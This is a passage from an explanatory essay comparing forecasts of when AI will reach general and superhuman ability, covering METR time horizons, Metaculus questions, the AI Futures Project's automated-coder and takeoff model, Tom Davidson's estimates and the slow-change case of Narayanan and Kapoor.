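The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above Mythos Preview's value. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours in under ten months. If it took until mid-2030, it would be doubling only once every three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. These errors are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too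 late, but they don't reliably show by how much, because AI can improve quickly on benchmarks and still be unable to do some occupations.

### One survey, two dates

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two achievements are nearly the same, since a machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job.

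The answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given likelihood. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. That seems right, since a considered opinion should not shift by decades when the question is reworded. The survey is more than three years old, and its respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the reasoning models.

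### Metaculus and its inconsistent dates

The public forecasting site Metaculus is one of the few sources with forecasts for both periods. The table shows its forecasts as listed in late October 2026. The last column gives the range containing the middle 50% of the forecast probability.

| Event | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
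| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months |

A weakly general AI is a single system that can do several things a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the examples of solving the mathematics part of a college entrance test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The definition of general AI is much stricter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls that definition too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, which an AI would not need for remote office work.

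The forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026, a month before they answered. A past date was possible because Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* uses the day somebody first publicly describes the system, even if judges decide later that it qualifies. The forecasters evidently thought an existing model might already meet the standard.

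The forecast for the second stretch, from weak AGI to superintelligence, comes from the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). The median answer fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 32.6 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027, the forecast date for weak AGI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before Metaculus's date for general AI.

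The robotics requirement might explain part of this mismatch, but another likely cause is that different people answer each question. About 1,900 forecasters had given a date for general AI, but only 357 had answered the question about superintelligence. The forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* describes a similar mismatch from years earlier, when Metaculus users expected superintelligence about ten months after weak AGI but general AI 11 years after weak AGI. One participant objected that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be accurate over such long periods, or for events without precedent. This is a good reason to treat the 28-month figure as a summary of opinion rather than a measurement.

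The forecasts are also unstable. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 put general AI 50 years away. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) recorded a median date of April 2030 by February 2025. The median then moved to July 2032 in August 2025 and to 2033 in February 2026, before returning to 2030 by October.

### When will AI replace the programmers?

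The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines this as the point when a frontier company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table shows how the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have changed. The April 2025 dates are for a slightly more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder".

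| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The dates moved later during 2025 mainly because the group corrected its model, not because AI progress was slower than it expected. The old version, for example, didn't account for software improvements becoming harder to find. The dates moved earlier in 2026 partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one year, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone would make the date about six months earlier.

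In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a method that it prefers to time horizons. The method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers work twice as fast with AI today, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiple of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

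This method depends heavily on the starting value, and the available measurements disagree.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Time to a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 times | survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |

METR thinks its own result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their gain. The date could therefore easily be a year off in either direction, even if the growth rate is right.

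Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that time horizons, programmer speed-ups and company revenue all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge in their update that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

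An automated coder also need not be human-level AI, because it could be excellent at software but bad at law or medicine. The group uses a separate milestone for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. According to an August comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029.

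### How earlier forecasts have fared

Some long-range forecasts of human-level AI have been too early and others too late, and the dates of several famous ones have not yet passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and since 2001 Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. All three started from estimates of the brain's computing power. Metaculus users at one point expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder, but the question was still open in October 2026.

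FutureSearch points out that most famous people in AI never make specific predictions, or never update them, so nobody can check how well they did. Forecasters who do publish numbers have had mixed results over short periods. The AI Futures Project judged in August that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario also wrongly had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Planned Obsolescence, by contrast, underestimated progress. Its January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked much too low by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

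Forecasters who predict benchmarks well do not seem to favor any particular date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as the others at predicting 2025.

### From a day's work to a year's work

A simple extrapolation shows what the recent trend would imply. In spring 2026 the best measured model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between them is:

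$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16} \approx 7$$

Kokotajlo estimates that the horizon now doubles every four months, though the average doubling time since 2019 is closer to seven months. The table counts from April 2026 and includes the same calculation for the 80% horizon, which started at 3.1 hours.

| Success rate | Doublings needed | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
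| 50% | 7 | 28 months, August 2028 | 49 months, May 2030 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 37 months, May 2029 | 65 months, September 2031 |

None of these is a date for superintelligence. A model with a one-year horizon would finish half of the year-long software projects that one skilled person can finish, which is far less than any definition of superintelligence requires. METR's tasks also have clear goals and scores, which most year-long projects lack.

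The trend might slow down or speed up. Seven doublings is a long way to extrapolate, and growth in computing power could slow before they are complete. Kokotajlo expects the trend to speed up eventually, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so the curve must at some point rise faster than any steady doubling. That follows from how he interprets time horizons, but it doesn't show when the change will come. In December 2025, his model put the automated coder in 2034 with steady doubling, and five years earlier with accelerating growth. With steady doubling every four months, the model put it in 2030.

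### How the AI Futures Model calculates takeoff

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to forecast the second stretch. It simulates a leading AI company and has three stages:

- In the first, AI learns to do all of the company's programming, which ends with the automated coder.
- In the second, AI develops "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the company's best researcher and can do all of its software research.
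- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence or progress fades.

The model uses the same equations throughout. Human researchers, AI labour and computing power, some of it used for experiments, determine how fast the company's software improves. Better software and more hardware raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at programming and research, and that speeds up the next improvement. The modellers run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates.

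The model treats programming as less and less important after the first stage. Once AI can write code almost instantly, the company still has only so much computing power for experiments, so the main way to speed up is to choose better experiments. Whether takeoff is fast therefore depends mostly on three quantities:

- How much more the best researchers learn from each experiment than average ones do. Lifland's median estimate is 4 times as much.
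- How quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.
- How quickly new ideas become harder to find.

These combine into the ratio $b$ between the time one doubling of research speed takes and the time the previous doubling took. In terms of the return to research $r$, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, the ratio is:

$$b = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

If $b$ is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. With Lifland's median values from December 2025, $b$ is about 1.2, so improvements in taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. But $b$ was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings, which make research 32 times as fast, would take about 11 months with $b$ at 0.7 and 30 months with $b$ at 1.2. Takeoffs in the model are faster because the company also buys more hardware and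 gets some benefit from better programming.

The next table shows the December 2025 results for the time between an automated coder and superintelligence. In the model, an AI is superintelligent if, at virtually all mental tasks, it is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's values | Lifland's own forecast |
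|---|---|---|
| under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland's forecast is faster than his model's because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design and production and to the rest of the economy. If the probability between one and three years is spread evenly, his median is a little over two years. The model's predicted takeoff is somewhat longer in the August version, which adds the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can use its latest discoveries.

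Halstead manually adjusted his forecast for the time from an automated coder to expert-level AI in two ways. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays. He also gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, because AI would probably speed up chip production if takeoff lasted that long. These limits are guesses, and they show how much the distribution's shape depends on judgement.

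The weakest input is probably how fast research taste improves. The group estimated it from how long AI had taken to cross the human range on other measures, which varied from a few years to about half a century. Kokotajlo doesn't have much trust in the model's forecast of when the automated coder will arrive, and he trusts its takeoff forecast even less.

### Tom Davidson's estimates

In the still widely quoted *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson concluded that AI would probably go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In his model, research sped up as AI took over more tasks, so the final stage was short.

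Davidson's model put AGI at 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. His estimate of takeoff has become more qualified. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

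The two results are compatible only if going from AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence takes no more than a few years' worth of progress at the recent pace. If it takes ten years' worth, the newer estimate makes a takeoff of less than a year unlikely. Nobody has a good way to measure how much progress is needed.

### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, is the best-known case for expecting slow change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that different things limit how fast AI methods can be developed, turned into products and adopted. In medicine or transport, for example, companies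 and regulators have to establish that a product is safe before many people use it.

Their argument is strong for the economy but weaker for superintelligence, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or airlines to adopt it. Slow adoption would still delay takeoff if AI has to learn management, medicine or diplomacy on the job, because it could gain experience only as fast as people let it do the work.

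Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They think few real tasks are like chess, where human ability is so limited that AI can go far beyond it. Some outcomes depend too much on chance for any intelligence to predict them well. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, no system will meet a definition of superintelligence that requires great superiority in virtually every domain. Progress in mathematics does not refute them, because mathematics, like chess, has an exact test of success.

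Takeoff can also be slow in the AI Futures Model. In some of its simulations, the software loop fades and AI can reach superintelligence only with more hardware. If only hardware improves, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 17 years at historical rates. The AI experts whom Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed in the early 2010s also thought a wait this long was possible, giving a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

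The Forecasting Research Institute's experts fall between the two camps. Their most likely outcome for 2040, at 35%, was that AI's impact would be comparable to that of electricity. They gave another 35% to larger impacts, including 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans.

### Adding the two stretches

In spring 2026 Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, asked five of its forecasters when superintelligence would arrive, meaning AI much better than the best human at every mental task. Sentinel told them to assume no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or companies. Their median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The earliest 10th percentile was October 2027, and at least one forecaster's 90th percentile was "never".

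That assumption is common. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has also forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. If its members expect any slowdown, the dates they actually expect are therefore later than the ones in these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus didn't ask their forecasters to assume that pace, so their answers should already account for any slowdown they expected.

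The table compares the totals. Where a forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns, the last column adds one year, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay from limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power. Lifland's date adds his December estimate of takeoff to his April median for the automated coder, and he had not yet made clear whether he was allowing for slowdowns. Adding medians gives only a rough result.

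| Forecast | What has to arrive | Central date | With a one-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | before February 2029 | before February 2030 |
| Metaculus | superintelligence, counted from weakly general AI | January 2030 | already included |
| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every mental task | 2031 | 2032 |
| Lifland | AI twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | late 2032 | late 2033 |
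| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mental occupation | about 2057 | already included |

Lifland and the experts disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. Definitions alone don't explain the range, since the experts' standard for AGI is lower than Lifland's for superintelligence, yet their date is about 25 years later. Definitions matter more to a single forecaster's estimates. One commenter told Sentinel that his median could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on how Sentinel specified the question.

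A one-year slowdown changes little in the table, but a stricter policy could change the total far more. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a plan that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. According to a reader's summary in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the pause is still in place in the late 2030s, when AI begins to help cure diseases. By Kokotajlo's dates, expert-level AI would be technically possible before 2029, so such a plan could extend the period of moderate capability by about ten years.

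### What the next year or two could settle

Researchers can already measure some of the things behind these disagreements. The most useful measurement would be how much AI speeds up programming, because across the plausible values, the automated coder arrives anywhere from 13 to 44 months after August 2026. A company could randomly assign tasks to programmers with and without the newest models and publish the difference in speed every six months. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from such measurements than from time horizons.

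METR's results will remain informative if it can build enough long tasks. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have to give up by 2027, because longer tasks cost more. It had not given up as of its November update. If the 80% horizon passes 8 hours in early 2027, the expert panel's forecast for that milestone will have been about three years too late. If growth falls back to one doubling a year, the AI Futures Project will have to move its dates later.

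Revenue is a cruder sign of whether AI is useful outside tests. Kokotajlo said fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would point to earlier dates, and twofold growth or less to later ones. The AI Futures Project reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but expected this growth to slow soon. One company's revenue can also rise because it takes customers from rivals.

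Research taste is harder to measure but more relevant to takeoff. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions that testers can check. The results were still unpublished in August. The hardest research decisions are those whose value stays unclear for years. Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction sooner by having AI systems and trained teams forecast the same elections.

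Faster progress on benchmarks would not persuade everyone that AGI is near. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. People like Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise as quickly as Lifland does and still expect AGI later, because they think the scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing real jobs. To settle that dispute, researchers would have to follow AI through whole jobs for months and record how often people had to step in.

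There will probably be even less evidence on the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo expected almost none during 2026, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact value of any parameter. The central unknown is how quickly AI's research taste would keep improving once it surpassed that of the best human researchers, and nobody can observe that until it happens.
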